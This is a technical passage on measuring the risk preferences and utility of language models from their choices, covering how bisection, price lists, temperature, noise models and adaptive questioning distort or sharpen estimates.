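Bisection is a quick way to find an indifference point. The analyst asks about the middle of a range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. For the lottery over 20 tokens, the range is 0 to 20 and the first question is about a sure 10. A perfectly consistent respondent with a certainty equivalent of 9 takes the sure 10, then prefers the lottery to sure amounts of 5, 7.5 and 8.75. These four answers narrow the range to 8.75 to 10.

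With the choice curve given earlier, the model takes the lottery at x = 10 about 27% of the time. When it does, the search moves to the range from 10 to 20 and can never return below 10. If the model answers correctly from there on, it takes the sure amount at 15, 12.5 and 11.25, and the search ends between 10 and 11.25. These answers are all consistent with one another, so the mistake can't be detected from the record. Because the lottery's expected value is 10, this result makes a risk-averse model look risk seeking.

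The chance that all four answers are correct is 0.73 × 0.98 × 0.82 × 0.56, or about 33%. Extra questions only narrow whatever range the search has already reached. If the analyst uses the midpoint of the final range as the estimate, the estimates from complete searches have a standard deviation of about 1.5 tokens, which is larger than the 1-token risk premium the analyst is trying to measure. In this example, errors in the two directions roughly cancel, so the average estimate over many complete searches is close to 9.

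Random errors do not offset each other in a search that stops at the first acceptance, such as Cooper and colleagues' series of gambles with decreasing risk. Suppose a model should refuse at four successive risk levels but accidentally accepts 10% of the time at each. The chance that the search stops too early is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and every such error makes the model look more willing to take risks than it is.

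### Errors add up along a chain

Suppose every answer in a tradeoff sequence, where each answer feeds into the next question, has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $0.50. If these errors add up from step to step, their variances add too. After four steps the variance is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the standard deviation is $1.00, twice that of a single answer. An instrument effect that raises every answer by $0.50 would add up to $2.00 over the same four steps, because the errors all go in the same direction.

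Curved utility makes this somewhat worse. Starting from $25, the respondent with square root utility should answer $36, $49, $64 and $81. If it answers $36.50 to the first question and makes no further mistakes, its fourth answer is $81.75, so the error has grown from 50 cents to 75 cents. If each step has its own random error with a standard deviation of 50 cents, the standard deviation after four steps is about $1.24.

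Errors build up less when a scale is split using certainty equivalents. If the halfway amount is wrong by 0.5, the next question uses a lottery between that amount and zero, and with nearly straight utility its certainty equivalent moves by only about 0.25. Including the error in the new answer itself, the quarter-way amount has a standard deviation of about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the halfway amount.

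### Random lapses pull a price list towards its middle

Some answers don't depend on the amounts on offer. A model might match a letter to the wrong option. It might also pick the first option regardless of what it is, which makes its choice effectively random if the analyst has shuffled the order.

Consider a price list with 11 rungs, offering sure amounts from 5 to 15 against the same lottery, and a model whose true switch is at 7.5. It should take the lottery at 5, 6 and 7 and the sure amount at the other eight rungs. A common way to locate the switch is to count the lottery choices and add them to 4.5, half a step below the lowest rung, which here gives 4.5 + 3 = 7.5. Now let the model answer by coin flip 20% of the time. Each answer is then wrong 10% of the time, and the expected number of lottery choices is

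3 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 3.5.

The counted switch moves to 8.0 and the risk premium falls from 2.5 to 2.0, so the model looks less risk averse than it is. More repeats will only bring the estimate closer to 8.0.

The direction of the error depends on the midpoint of the list. Lapses pull the count towards the middle rung, which here is 10, so the result is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.0. On a list from 1 to 9, the same model would appear to switch at 7.0 and look more risk averse. On Holt and Laury's list of ten choices, a model that answered entirely at random would make five safe choices on average, one more than a risk-neutral respondent would.

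Hesitation near the switch distorts the result far less. If the model never lapses but follows a logistic choice curve centred on 7.5, the counted switch moves only to about 7.55, because errors on either side nearly cancel. An analyst can tell the two patterns apart by asking about each rung many times, because lapses make the choice curve level off at 10% and 90% instead of approaching 0% and 100%. The curve still crosses 50% between 7 and 8, so using that crossing as the switch avoids the error that counting introduces. Formal noise models can also estimate the lapse rate.

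### The limits of temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise. If the model answers with one letter and no reasoning, it will take the sure amount whenever that option has the higher logit, which in the bisection example means whenever x is above 9. Bisection then never continues into the wrong half of the range, and the standard gamble and the tradeoff method work as they would with a perfectly consistent person. An analyst can still find thresholds between lotteries and, if the model's choices satisfy the axioms, use them to construct an interval scale.

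Temperature zero, however, discards the information in choice frequencies. Suppose the logit gap in favour of the sure amount is 0.1 × (x − 9) for one model and 10 × (x − 9) for another. At x = 10 and temperature 1, the first model takes the sure amount 52% of the time and the second almost always does. At temperature zero they give identical answers. A method that derives utilities from frequencies would then have no variation in frequencies to use. An analyst could still find the threshold, but not how weak the first model's preference is.

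Instrument effects remain. The model that leans towards the first option now switches at exactly 8.5 every time, and an analyst could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. Numerical differences also remain, but they hardly matter for a one-letter answer. If they shift the logit gap by at most 0.02, they can change the answer only when x is within 0.02 of the threshold.

They matter more in a long chain of reasoning, where any near-tie between tokens can redirect the rest of the text. Temperature zero has another problem with reasoning models, because it selects the most probable token at each step, which may not lead to the most common final answer. In the earlier example, 60% of chains focused on expected value and nearly always led to "A", while the rest focused on safety and usually led to "B". Suppose the chains about safety all begin with the same word, while those about expected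 value are split evenly between two other words. The safety word then has a probability of 40%, and the other two have 30% each. At temperature zero the model always begins the chain about safety and will probably answer "B" every time. Researchers cannot always turn the reasoning off either. Hung reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rejected every call that tried to do so.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, show that a low temperature can hide variation in a model's answers. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose a destination from 300 airports for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. In 300 separate calls at temperature 0.2, the model chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At temperature 1, it chose O'Hare in 97% of calls and Chicago Midway in the other 3%. If the choice depends on a single token, the softmax formula predicts this result, because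 odds of 97 to 3 at temperature 1 become (97/3)⁵ to 1, or about 35 million to 1, at temperature 0.2.

Asking a model to state its probabilities may not recover the missing information, because the stated probabilities can differ widely from how often it chooses each option. When Huang and colleagues had the same model write out a probability for each airport, its answers covered 35 destinations at temperature 0.2 and 34 at temperature 1. The five most probable airports together received 58% of the probability at the lower temperature and 46% at the higher. The stated probabilities and the sampled choices were more than 0.6 apart at both temperatures, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Sampling noise was not the main cause of the spread, because pooled answers still covered 27 destinations at temperature zero, compared with 32 at temperature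 0.2.

Huang and colleagues interpret the single choices as the model's top pick and the stated probabilities as its beliefs about all the options. The stated probabilities could also be the model's estimate of where travellers in general go. In either case, a model that gives a 60% probability of taking a lottery might take it every time.

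## Statistical models that turn choice frequencies into utilities

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people facing the same risky choice twice give the same answer only about 75–85% of the time on average. An analyst can use answer frequencies in two ways. One is to find where a respondent is indifferent, then derive the utility scale from the gambles as before. The other is to derive the scale from the frequencies themselves, which requires a statistical model linking the size of a utility gap to the frequency of each answer.

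### Mosteller and Nogee's dice games

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) used frequencies only to find indifference points. They counted a person as indifferent to a gamble if the person accepted it half the time. They borrowed the idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who in the 1920s studied how people compare pairs of stimuli, such as two lights. Because people's answers fluctuated, Thurstone counted a light as the brighter one if a person picked it more than half the time.

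Moscati (2016) describes the experiment in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen received $1 at the start of each session and repeatedly decided whether to play a dice game. The experimenters showed them a hand of five numbers, ranked as in poker, and told them the odds of beating it with a roll of five dice. A subject who played won a stated prize for beating the hand and lost 5 cents otherwise. For each hand, the experimenters varied the prize rather than the odds, because most people are more familiar with sums of money than with probabilities.

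Seven hands gave seven points on each subject's utility curve. Mosteller and Nogee set u(0) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1. If a subject with a probability p of winning is indifferent when the prize is M, then

p·u(M) + (1 − p)·(−1) = 0, and so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

A hand with a one-third chance of winning therefore identifies the amount with a utility of 2, which is 10 cents for a risk-neutral subject. A subject who accepts half the time only when the prize reaches 12 cents is risk averse. The hardest hand, with about a 1% chance of winning, identifies the amount with a utility of 101.

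The method produced a curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be risk averse and the guardsmen risk seeking. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices in a more complicated game with two hands. They judged these predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". The curves are open to doubt because the calculation assumes that participants acted on the stated odds. Also, every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so anyone who enjoyed gambling for its own sake would look less risk averse.

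The experiment needed only one assumption about the randomness, that a 50% choice frequency means indifference. Mosteller and Nogee did not use other frequencies, such as 60% or 90%, to measure utility gaps.

### Three models of the randomness

An analyst who wants to interpret frequencies other than 50% has to say why the answers vary. The most common answer is the random utility model. Each option has a fixed utility, which for a lottery X is its expected utility U(X), plus a random amount drawn afresh on each occasion, and the respondent picks the option with the higher total. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's work, the probability of choosing X over Y is

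P(X) = Φ((U(X) − U(Y)) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the noise scale. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve, the result is the logistic form associated with the psychologist Duncan Luce:

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(X) − U(Y)) / s)).

The logistic form is the softmax formula for two tokens, with utilities in place of logits and s in place of the temperature. The logistic and normal forms give similar results in the middle of the range of choice probabilities. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A should beat C 92% of the time with normal noise and 91% with logistic noise.

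In a random preference model, the utility function itself varies. On each occasion the respondent draws a degree of risk aversion and then follows it without error. Take the power function u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1 − r) from Holt and Laury's price list, where a higher r means more risk aversion, and let r* be the value at which a risky option X and a safer option Y are equally good. If the draws follow a logistic distribution centred on r, then

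P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r* − r) / s)).

Here s is the spread of the respondent's risk aversion, so it has the units of r, not of utility. If a reasoning model's chains of thought focus sometimes on expected value and sometimes on safety, this description may fit the model better than additive noise does.

In the simplest model, the respondent has a fixed preference but picks the wrong option with a constant probability κ, called the lapse rate, however much the options differ in utility. This model alone can't measure that difference, so analysts usually combine it with additive noise or random preferences. If one of those models gives a probability P of choosing an option, lapses change it to κ + (1 − 2κ)·P.

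The models' predictions differ most clearly when one option dominates the other, meaning that everyone who prefers more to less should choose it. For example, a 50% chance of 11 tokens dominates a 50% chance of 10 tokens. With linear utility, the expected utilities differ by half a token, so a respondent with logistic noise on a scale of one token will choose the worse lottery 38% of the time. A respondent with random preferences will never choose it, because every utility function it might draw favours the 11 tokens. A respondent with a constant lapse rate will choose it with probability κ, even if the 11 tokens are raised to 1,000.

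People do choose dominated options, but rarely. Wilcox (2008) notes in *Stochastically more risk averse* that additive noise predicts this rarity poorly, and he attributes errors in such pairs to lapses alone. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) favours random preferences, but adds a lapse rate because random preferences alone predict that nobody ever chooses a dominated option. Language models also seem to avoid dominated options. Buchanan and Foster report near-perfect scores when one asset beats another on both return and risk. An analyst who fits additive noise to a model's choices should therefore check such pairs separately.

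Another test is to dilute both options. Suppose a respondent chooses X over Y 76% of the time, and the analyst then replaces each option with a coin toss between that option and nothing. This halves the difference in expected utility, so with additive logistic noise the frequency should fall to 64%. With random preferences it should stay at 76%, because each drawn utility function satisfies independence and so ranks the diluted options as it ranked the originals. Chen and Liu cite a theorem by Gul and Pesendorfer that choices come from randomly drawn von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities if and only if they meet four conditions, one of which is this invariance. An analyst who overlooked additive noise could mistake the drop to 64% for a violation of independence.

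### What the frequencies can identify

In the additive model, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their utility difference divided by the noise scale. With logistic noise, a choice frequency of 73% means that this ratio is about 1. The utility difference could be 1 with a noise scale of 1, or 50 with a noise scale of 50, and more data can't distinguish these cases.

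The analyst therefore has to choose a unit, either by setting s = 1, which makes the noise scale the unit of utility, or by fixing the utilities of two outcomes and estimating s. Chen and Liu fix the utility of zero at 0 and that of the largest amount at 1, and estimate the rest of the utility curve together with the noise scale from choices between lotteries. They assume no parametric family but require the curve to rise without ever getting steeper. This rules out risk seeking, so an analyst would need some evidence that a language model is risk averse before using the method. Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated decision-maker whose true utilities they knew.

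The choice of unit matters when someone changes a model's temperature. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, the logit gap in favour of the lottery over B was 10 × (p − 0.8) at temperature 1, where p was the chance of A. Setting u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1 gives u(B) = 0.8 and a noise scale of 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 leaves u(B) at 0.8 and halves the noise scale to 0.05. Fixing the noise scale s at 1 instead puts A 10 units above C at temperature 1 and 20 units above it at temperature 0.5.

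Comparisons between AI models have the same problem. If one model chooses A over B 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time, the second model's utility gap between A and B may be twice as large, or its choices may be half as noisy.

Even within a single model, the analyst has to assume that the noise scale is the same for every pair of options, or that it varies in a known way. If a longer description of two options doubles the noise, a utility gap that produced a frequency of 76% would now produce 64%, and the analyst would conclude that the gap had halved. Buchanan and Foster explicitly assume that the factor that converts utility differences into logits is constant across prompts.

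### When additive noise reverses the effect of risk aversion

The unit also causes problems when an analyst uses additive noise to estimate risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. With the power function, the two options are equally good at r = 0.19, and anyone with a higher r prefers the $5. The probability of gambling should therefore keep falling as r rises. The table shows this probability under logistic noise. The noise scale is 1 for additive noise and 0.1 for the two alternatives, so only the direction of change within each column matters.

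| Risk aversion r | Additive noise | Random preferences | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 0.4% | 14% |
| 2 | 33% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

With additive noise, the probability falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then climbs back towards 50%, because the power function shrinks all the utility differences as r grows. The gap between u($1) and u($60) is 59 at r = 0, about 1 at r = 2 and only 0.25 at r = 5. This shrinkage is not evidence about the respondent, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. But the noise stays the same size, so it eventually becomes much larger than the differences.

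As a result, one frequency can fit two very different respondents. A respondent who gambles 33% of the time could have an r of 0.32 or 2. No value of r fits a respondent who gambles 5% of the time at this noise scale, and the best estimate would be 0.75 however cautious the respondent really is. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the probability of choosing the riskier gamble eventually rises with r for every pair in which less risk-averse people prefer one gamble and more risk-averse people prefer the other. Their proof covers the two most common families of utility functions and does not require logistic noise. In the power family, multiplying all the payoffs by a large enough factor lowers the turning point towards the value of r at which the two gambles are equally good.

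They also fitted both models to existing data from 253 Danish adults, who had made 7,928 choices in price lists like Holt and Laury's. The average r was 0.66 in the additive noise model and 0.75 in the random preference model. For the most risk-averse fifth of participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The true values are unknown, so the data can't confirm the higher estimates, but the difference grows with risk aversion, as the theory predicts. The estimated precision (the inverse of the noise scale) rose from 0.3 for the full sample to 129 for the most risk-averse fifth in the additive noise model, while it stayed between 2.5 and 2.9 in the random preference model.

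Random preferences avoid the reversal because the noise applies to r itself. Wilcox keeps the noise on the utilities but makes it proportional to the range of outcomes in each choice. In his contextual utility model,

P(X) = F((U(X) − U(Y)) / (s × [u(best) − u(worst)])),

where F is the normal or logistic curve, and "best" and "worst" are the best and worst outcomes in that pair of lotteries. The power function shrinks the numerator and the range together, so the shrinkage cancels. Wilcox took the idea from experiments on perception, in which listeners confused particular tones more often when the experiment covered a wider range of tones.

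Fixing the range once for a whole experiment would not prevent the reversal. Wilcox shows that if an experiment uses prizes of £0, £50, £100 and £150, a utility function that always runs from 0 to 1 over these prizes can still produce it for lotteries that pay only £50, £100 or £150.

Wilcox's guarantee for contextual utility covers only pairs of lotteries built from the same three outcomes, and Apesteguia and Ballester argue that the reversal can return with more outcomes. However, Wilcox found that contextual utility predicted people's choices in a well-known dataset better than random preferences did, so neither remedy is clearly superior. Buchanan and Foster instead choose a utility function that is linear in the risk-aversion parameter, so the utility difference between two options never changes direction as the parameter rises.

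These modeling choices can affect the results as much as the theory of preference does. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, suggests that the noise model may matter more for predicting people's choices than whether the analyst allows for probability weighting.

### Two scales from the same respondent

Suppose a model takes A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time. With logistic noise of constant scale, each gap in utility is 1.15 times the noise scale, so B lies halfway between C and A. If u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1, then u(B) = 0.5. Suppose the same model also chooses between B for certain and a lottery over A and C, and takes each option half the time when the chance of A is 80%. The standard gamble then gives u(B) = 0.8.

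Both procedures yield an interval scale, but under different assumptions. The frequency-based scale assumes a known noise distribution with constant spread. It does not assume expected utility, because it is built from choices without lotteries. The lottery-based scale does assume expected utility. When answers vary, it also assumes that a 50% choice frequency means indifference, but it does not otherwise depend on the shape of the noise.

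The two scales can't both describe this model. On the lottery-based scale, the gap between A and B is 0.2 and the gap between B and C is 0.8. If a gap of 0.2 produces a frequency of 76%, the noise scale is 0.2/1.15, or 0.17, and a gap of 0.8 should produce a frequency of about 99%. But the model chose B over C only 76% of the time. The frequency-based scale also wrongly implies that the model would be indifferent at a 50% chance of A, when it was indifferent at 80%. An analyst can run this test on any model by asking both kinds of question.

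A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The noise may be larger when the model compares B with C, or the model may weight probabilities. The weighting function from the earlier examples, which was fitted to people, gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.69. That would lower u(B) from 0.8 to 0.69 and close about a third of the distance to 0.5. The analyst can also check whether the frequencies are consistent with one another by offering A and C directly. If A beats C about 91% of the time, constant logistic noise fits all three frequencies, and the conflict with the gambles remains. If A beats C only 76% of the time, constant noise can't fit even the direct choices.

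Agreement would still depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose B had beaten C 99% of the time. The frequencies would then give u(B) = 0.80 with logistic noise, 0.77 with normal noise, and 0.65 if the noise in each comparison were spread evenly over a fixed range. Under all three assumptions, A beats C more than 99.6% of the time, so telling them apart would take a great many repeats. Lapses add to the uncertainty. If the model gives the wrong answer 1% of the time whatever the options are, the highest possible frequency is 99%, and the gap between B and C could be any size above some minimum.

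The same caution applies to the utilities that Trhlik and colleagues fitted to choices among 50 outcomes, and to those from other studies that fit Thurstone's model to language models' choices. If the noise model is right, these utilities are on an interval scale, so the gaps between them can be compared. But only choices between lotteries can show whether the utilities predict how a language model trades off risks.

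### Could frequency still measure strength of preference?

Defenders of frequency-based scales can reply that inconsistent answers are evidence that the options are close in value. People mix up two lights more often when the lights are nearly equal in brightness, and a respondent who changes its answer half the time presumably sees less difference between the options than one who never does. Mosteller and Nogee thought that preference comes in degrees, and they criticised von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for assuming too much consistency. The defenders' argument makes it reasonable to expect larger gaps to produce higher frequencies in general, but it doesn't show that equal frequencies mean equal gaps on the lottery-based scale.

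Choice frequencies measure the strength of a preference only if the comparisons are equally difficult. A model might choose $101 over $100 99% of the time. Taken literally, the logistic formula makes the extra dollar worth 4.6 times the noise scale, so the noise scale is about 22 cents. If the model's utility for money is nearly linear, it should then be just as reliable when it chooses between $50 for certain and a lottery that it values at $49. If its choices there stay mixed even when the two values differ by several dollars, the 99% reflects how easy the first comparison was rather than how strong the preference was.

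The frequencies would also have to stay the same when irrelevant features of the question change. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of two unchanged assets to the other, even though its preference order was fairly stable. The same pair could therefore have different utility gaps depending on whether the question offered two options or three.

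If a language model answers with a single token, the noise from sampling is exactly logistic and its scale is the temperature, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the noise distribution, as they would with people. But this only explains how gaps between logits become choice frequencies. Treating those gaps as utility gaps also requires Buchanan and Foster's assumption of a constant conversion factor. For a reasoning model, the choice probability is an average over many chains of thought, so even the logistic form may not hold.

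Lotteries can test the added assumption. The analyst picks several outcomes between C and A, offers each one against a lottery over A and C, and plots the log odds of choosing the lottery against the chance of A. If expected utility and constant logistic noise both hold, each outcome gives a straight line that crosses zero where the chance of A equals that outcome's utility, and all the lines have the same slope, 1/s. That slope should also predict the direct choices. In the example with a noise scale of 0.1, the model should take A over B 88% of the time, because the utility gap of 0.2 is twice the noise scale. If it does, the choice frequencies and the lotteries support the same utility scale.

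## Choosing the questions and the number of repetitions

An analyst has to estimate every choice frequency from repeated answers. With a limited number of questions, the analyst must decide which amounts to ask about and how many times to ask about each.

### How precisely repeats locate an indifference point

Take again the lottery with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing. Let the probability that a model prefers a sure amount x be

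P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m))).

Here m is the indifference point, and the slope β is the amount by which each extra token raises the log odds of taking the sure amount. If the analyst asks n times about an amount close to m, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The choice curve rises by β/4 per token near 50%, so the standard error of m is about

(0.5/√n) / (β/4) = 2/(β√n).

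With β = 1, 100 answers estimate the risk premium with a standard error of 0.2 tokens, which is enough to detect a premium of 1 token. Halving the standard error takes 400 answers. If the model answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles β, so 25 answers at temperature 0.5 give the same standard error as 100 at temperature 1.

The formula covers only sampling noise. It leaves out, for example, the half-token shift caused by a tendency to choose the first option, which is larger than the standard error after 100 answers.

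### Why some easy questions are still needed

Answers to questions far from the indifference point give little information about where it is. With β = 1, a model with m = 8 would take a sure 14 tokens 99.8% of the time, and a model with m = 10 would do so 98.2% of the time, so it takes many answers to tell them apart. Each answer adds β²p(1 − p) to the precision of m (one divided by the squared standard error), where p is the choice probability. At the indifference point, p(1 − p) is 0.25, but five tokens away it is only 0.0066, so about 38 answers at that distance add as much precision as one answer at m.

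The analyst doesn't know m in advance, so some of this waste is unavoidable. Suppose m is 9 and the analyst makes 20 offers at each whole number of tokens from 4 to 14. These 220 answers give a standard error of about 0.22, the same as 80 answers at 9 tokens would give.

The slope, β, also can't be estimated from answers at a single amount. If a model takes a sure 10 tokens 60% of the time, its indifference point, m, is 9.6 if β is 1 and 9.2 if β is 0.5. The best amounts for estimating β are those at which the model takes the sure option about 8% and 92% of the time. If m is 9 and β is 1, these are 6.6 and 11.4 tokens. Dividing 100 answers equally between them gives a standard error of 0.15 for β, but 0.36 for m.

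Even easier questions detect lapses, and researchers who study perception call them catch trials. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that adaptive procedures need catch trials because most of the questions these procedures ask are hard and provide little information about the top of the curve, where lapses show. In *Psychophysics with children*, participants each answered 16 catch trials, and most made no errors. But 16 correct answers are compatible with a lapse rate as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row, which is feasible with a language model.

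A sure 18 tokens is a safer catch question than a sure 20. The sure 20 dominates the lottery, and models seem to be unusually reliable when one option dominates, so that question could miss lapses that occur elsewhere. A sure 18 doesn't dominate, because the lottery could still yield more.

### When to repeat and when to use finer steps

Repetition helps only if the answers vary. Suppose β = 20 and m = 9.4. The model almost always chooses the lottery over a sure 9 tokens, and a sure 10 tokens over the lottery, so 100 repeats of each question show only that m is between 9 and 10. Asking about 9.5 and then 9.25 tokens narrows the range right away. If β = 0.1, moving the offer from 9 to 9.5 tokens changes the choice probability by only about one percentage point, and even 100 repeats leave a standard error of 2 tokens in the estimate of m.

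The practical rule is to repeat questions for a noisy model and use finer steps between amounts for a nearly deterministic one. A short trial with widely spaced amounts, each offered perhaps ten times, will usually show which case applies. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) reports an extreme case in which Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, chose the risky option with 100% probability in all four test gambles, including a 5% chance of $100 over a certain $5. Repeating that question would add nothing, and an analyst would have to raise the $5 to find an amount at which the model switches to the certain payment.

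### Searches that tolerate wrong answers

Unlike plain bisection, a staircase can recover from an early mistake, because it moves one step at a time. The analyst lowers the sure amount by one token whenever the model takes it and raises it by one whenever the model takes the lottery. Suppose m is 9 and the search starts at 12. Two correct answers bring the sure amount to 10. If the model then takes the lottery by mistake, the amount goes back up to 11, and two more correct answers bring it to 9, so the mistake adds two questions. Over time, the sure amounts stay close to the one at which the model is equally likely to take either option.

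A common estimate averages the amounts at which the staircase changes direction. In simulations with lapses, *Psychophysics with children* found that fitting a choice curve to all the answers gave less biased estimates than this average, even when the curve made no allowance for lapses.

Bayesian methods use every answer to update the probabilities of hypotheses about both the indifference point and the noise. Suppose the analyst considers only four hypotheses, all equally likely at first. The certainty equivalent of the lottery is either 8 or 10 tokens, and β is either 2 (consistent answers) or 0.5 (noisy answers). The analyst offers 9 tokens as the alternative to the lottery, and the model takes the lottery. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. The analyst next offers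 12 tokens, and the model takes the lottery again.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of lottery over 9 | After first answer | Chance of lottery over 12 | After second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 8, β = 2 | 25% | 12% | 6% | 0.03% | below 0.1% |
| m = 8, β = 0.5 | 25% | 38% | 19% | 12% | 20% |
| m = 10, β = 2 | 25% | 88% | 44% | 1.8% | 7% |
| m = 10, β = 0.5 | 25% | 62% | 31% | 27% | 73% |

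The first answer raises the probability that m = 10 from 50% to 75% but leaves the two slopes equally likely. The second answer is unlikely under every hypothesis but least unlikely if the model is noisy, so the probability of the noisy slope rises to 93%. The probability that m = 10 rises only to 80%.

The same probabilities can guide the choice of question. For each possible offer, the analyst calculates how much the answer would reduce uncertainty on average, then chooses the offer with the largest reduction. Before the first question, the four hypotheses are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An offer of 9 tokens would remove 0.26 bits on average, and an offer of 14 only 0.05. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* describes the Ψ method, which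 applies this rule to a fine grid of thresholds and slopes.

Fixing the slope in advance would simplify the calculation but could bias the estimated threshold. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* found this bias in simulated Bayesian searches of 30 questions when the assumed curve was too steep, and its direction depended on the task.

### What adaptive questioning gains and risks

Economists have used the Bayesian approach to measure people's attitudes to risk, and some studies of language models also select pairs of outcomes adaptively. UBC Sauder's *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* describes a test with only 16 choices. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that starts from a model of preferences and selects each question based on the previous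 answers. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, its estimates were also more stable over time and took less time to collect.

These gains depend on having the right model of preferences. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compares adaptive with random questions in simulations of risky choice. When the simulated respondent maximised expected utility, as the analyst assumed, both methods reached the best estimate, but the adaptive one did so faster. When the respondent followed cumulative prospect theory, which includes probability weighting, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. An adaptive method favours questions that look informative under the assumed theory, so it can neglect those that would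 show where the theory is wrong.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) tested ways of choosing lotteries to find out which of four theories a respondent follows. When answers were noisy, three selection rules did significantly worse than choosing questions at random. One of them, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. This is probably a problem because an answer can be hard to predict just because it is noisy, and such an answer provides little information. For example, if every theory predicts a 50% chance of each answer, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but doesn't help distinguish the theories.

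With people, the need to limit the number of questions may justify the risks of adaptive questioning. An analyst can ask a language model more questions, so it is possible to start with a fixed or random set and use adaptive questions only to refine the estimate. The analyst can also use the first set to test the assumed theory.

### Estimating the utility curve and the noise together

Chen and Liu estimate the utility curve u and the noise scale s by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. The logistic formula gives the probability of each answer, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. Chen and Liu search over the scaled utilities u(x)/s instead of over u and s separately. This makes the problem convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They set the utility of the largest amount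 to 1, which makes its scaled utility 1/s, so they can recover s from it.

The answers determine utilities only at the payoffs that appear in the lotteries, and the method joins these points with straight lines. Chen and Liu require the curve to rise without getting steeper, and they cap its slope. An analyst who doubts that a model is risk averse can allow the curve to steepen and still solve the problem in the same way.

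The noise scale is also hard to estimate for nearly deterministic models. If some permitted curve is consistent with every answer, reducing the noise scale always makes the answers more probable. The estimate then falls to whatever minimum the analyst has set and gives no information about the model.

The choice of lotteries determines which utilities the data can separate. Suppose the payoffs are 0, 10 and 20 tokens. Comparing a sure 10 with a 50% chance of 20 measures u(10) − 0.5·u(20), divided by the noise scale. Comparing a 50% chance of 10 with a 25% chance of 20 measures half the same quantity, so it doesn't help separate u(10) from u(20). If the first quantity is 0.1, the scaled utilities of 10 and 20 tokens could be 0.6 and 1, or 5.1 and 10. Comparing a sure 10 with a 90% chance of 20 would distinguish these possibilities. With more payoffs, the analyst needs at least as many independent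 comparisons as unknown utilities.

Chen and Liu recommend comparisons that are as different as possible, ideally at right angles when written as vectors of probability differences. This criterion leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown utilities, so it can lead to questions with obvious answers. In the example, the comparison at right angles to the first is a choice between nothing and a gamble that gives 10 with probability one-third and 20 with probability two-thirds. The gamble dominates, and models with additive noise describe such choices poorly.

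More payoffs give a more detailed curve but require more questions. Chen and Liu suggest adding one payoff per round and asking as many new questions in each round as there are payoffs. Starting from 5 payoffs, 20 rounds would take 290 questions and end with 24 payoffs. They ran their numerical tests on randomly generated lotteries and did not try this schedule.

Chen and Liu ran those tests on a simulated respondent with a known, steadily flattening utility curve from $0 to $100,000 and a noise scale of 10, and averaged the results over 30 runs. With 200 payoffs and 1,000 questions, the largest error in the scaled utilities was 0.154 when the questions covered every direction and 0.236 when they did not. Errors fell as the number of questions grew, and they fell faster when the fit required the curve to rise and flatten. The simulated respondent's curve had that shape, so the tests do not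 show what the requirement would do to the errors if a respondent's curve did not.

With a noise scale of 10 and utilities between 0 and 1, the respondent would choose a certain $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Its scaled utilities range from 0 to 0.1, so an error of 0.154 is larger than the entire range. Even if all 5,000 questions in the longest tests had compared $100,000 with nothing, the standard error of the top value would have been 2/√5,000, or 0.028, which is more than a quarter of the range.

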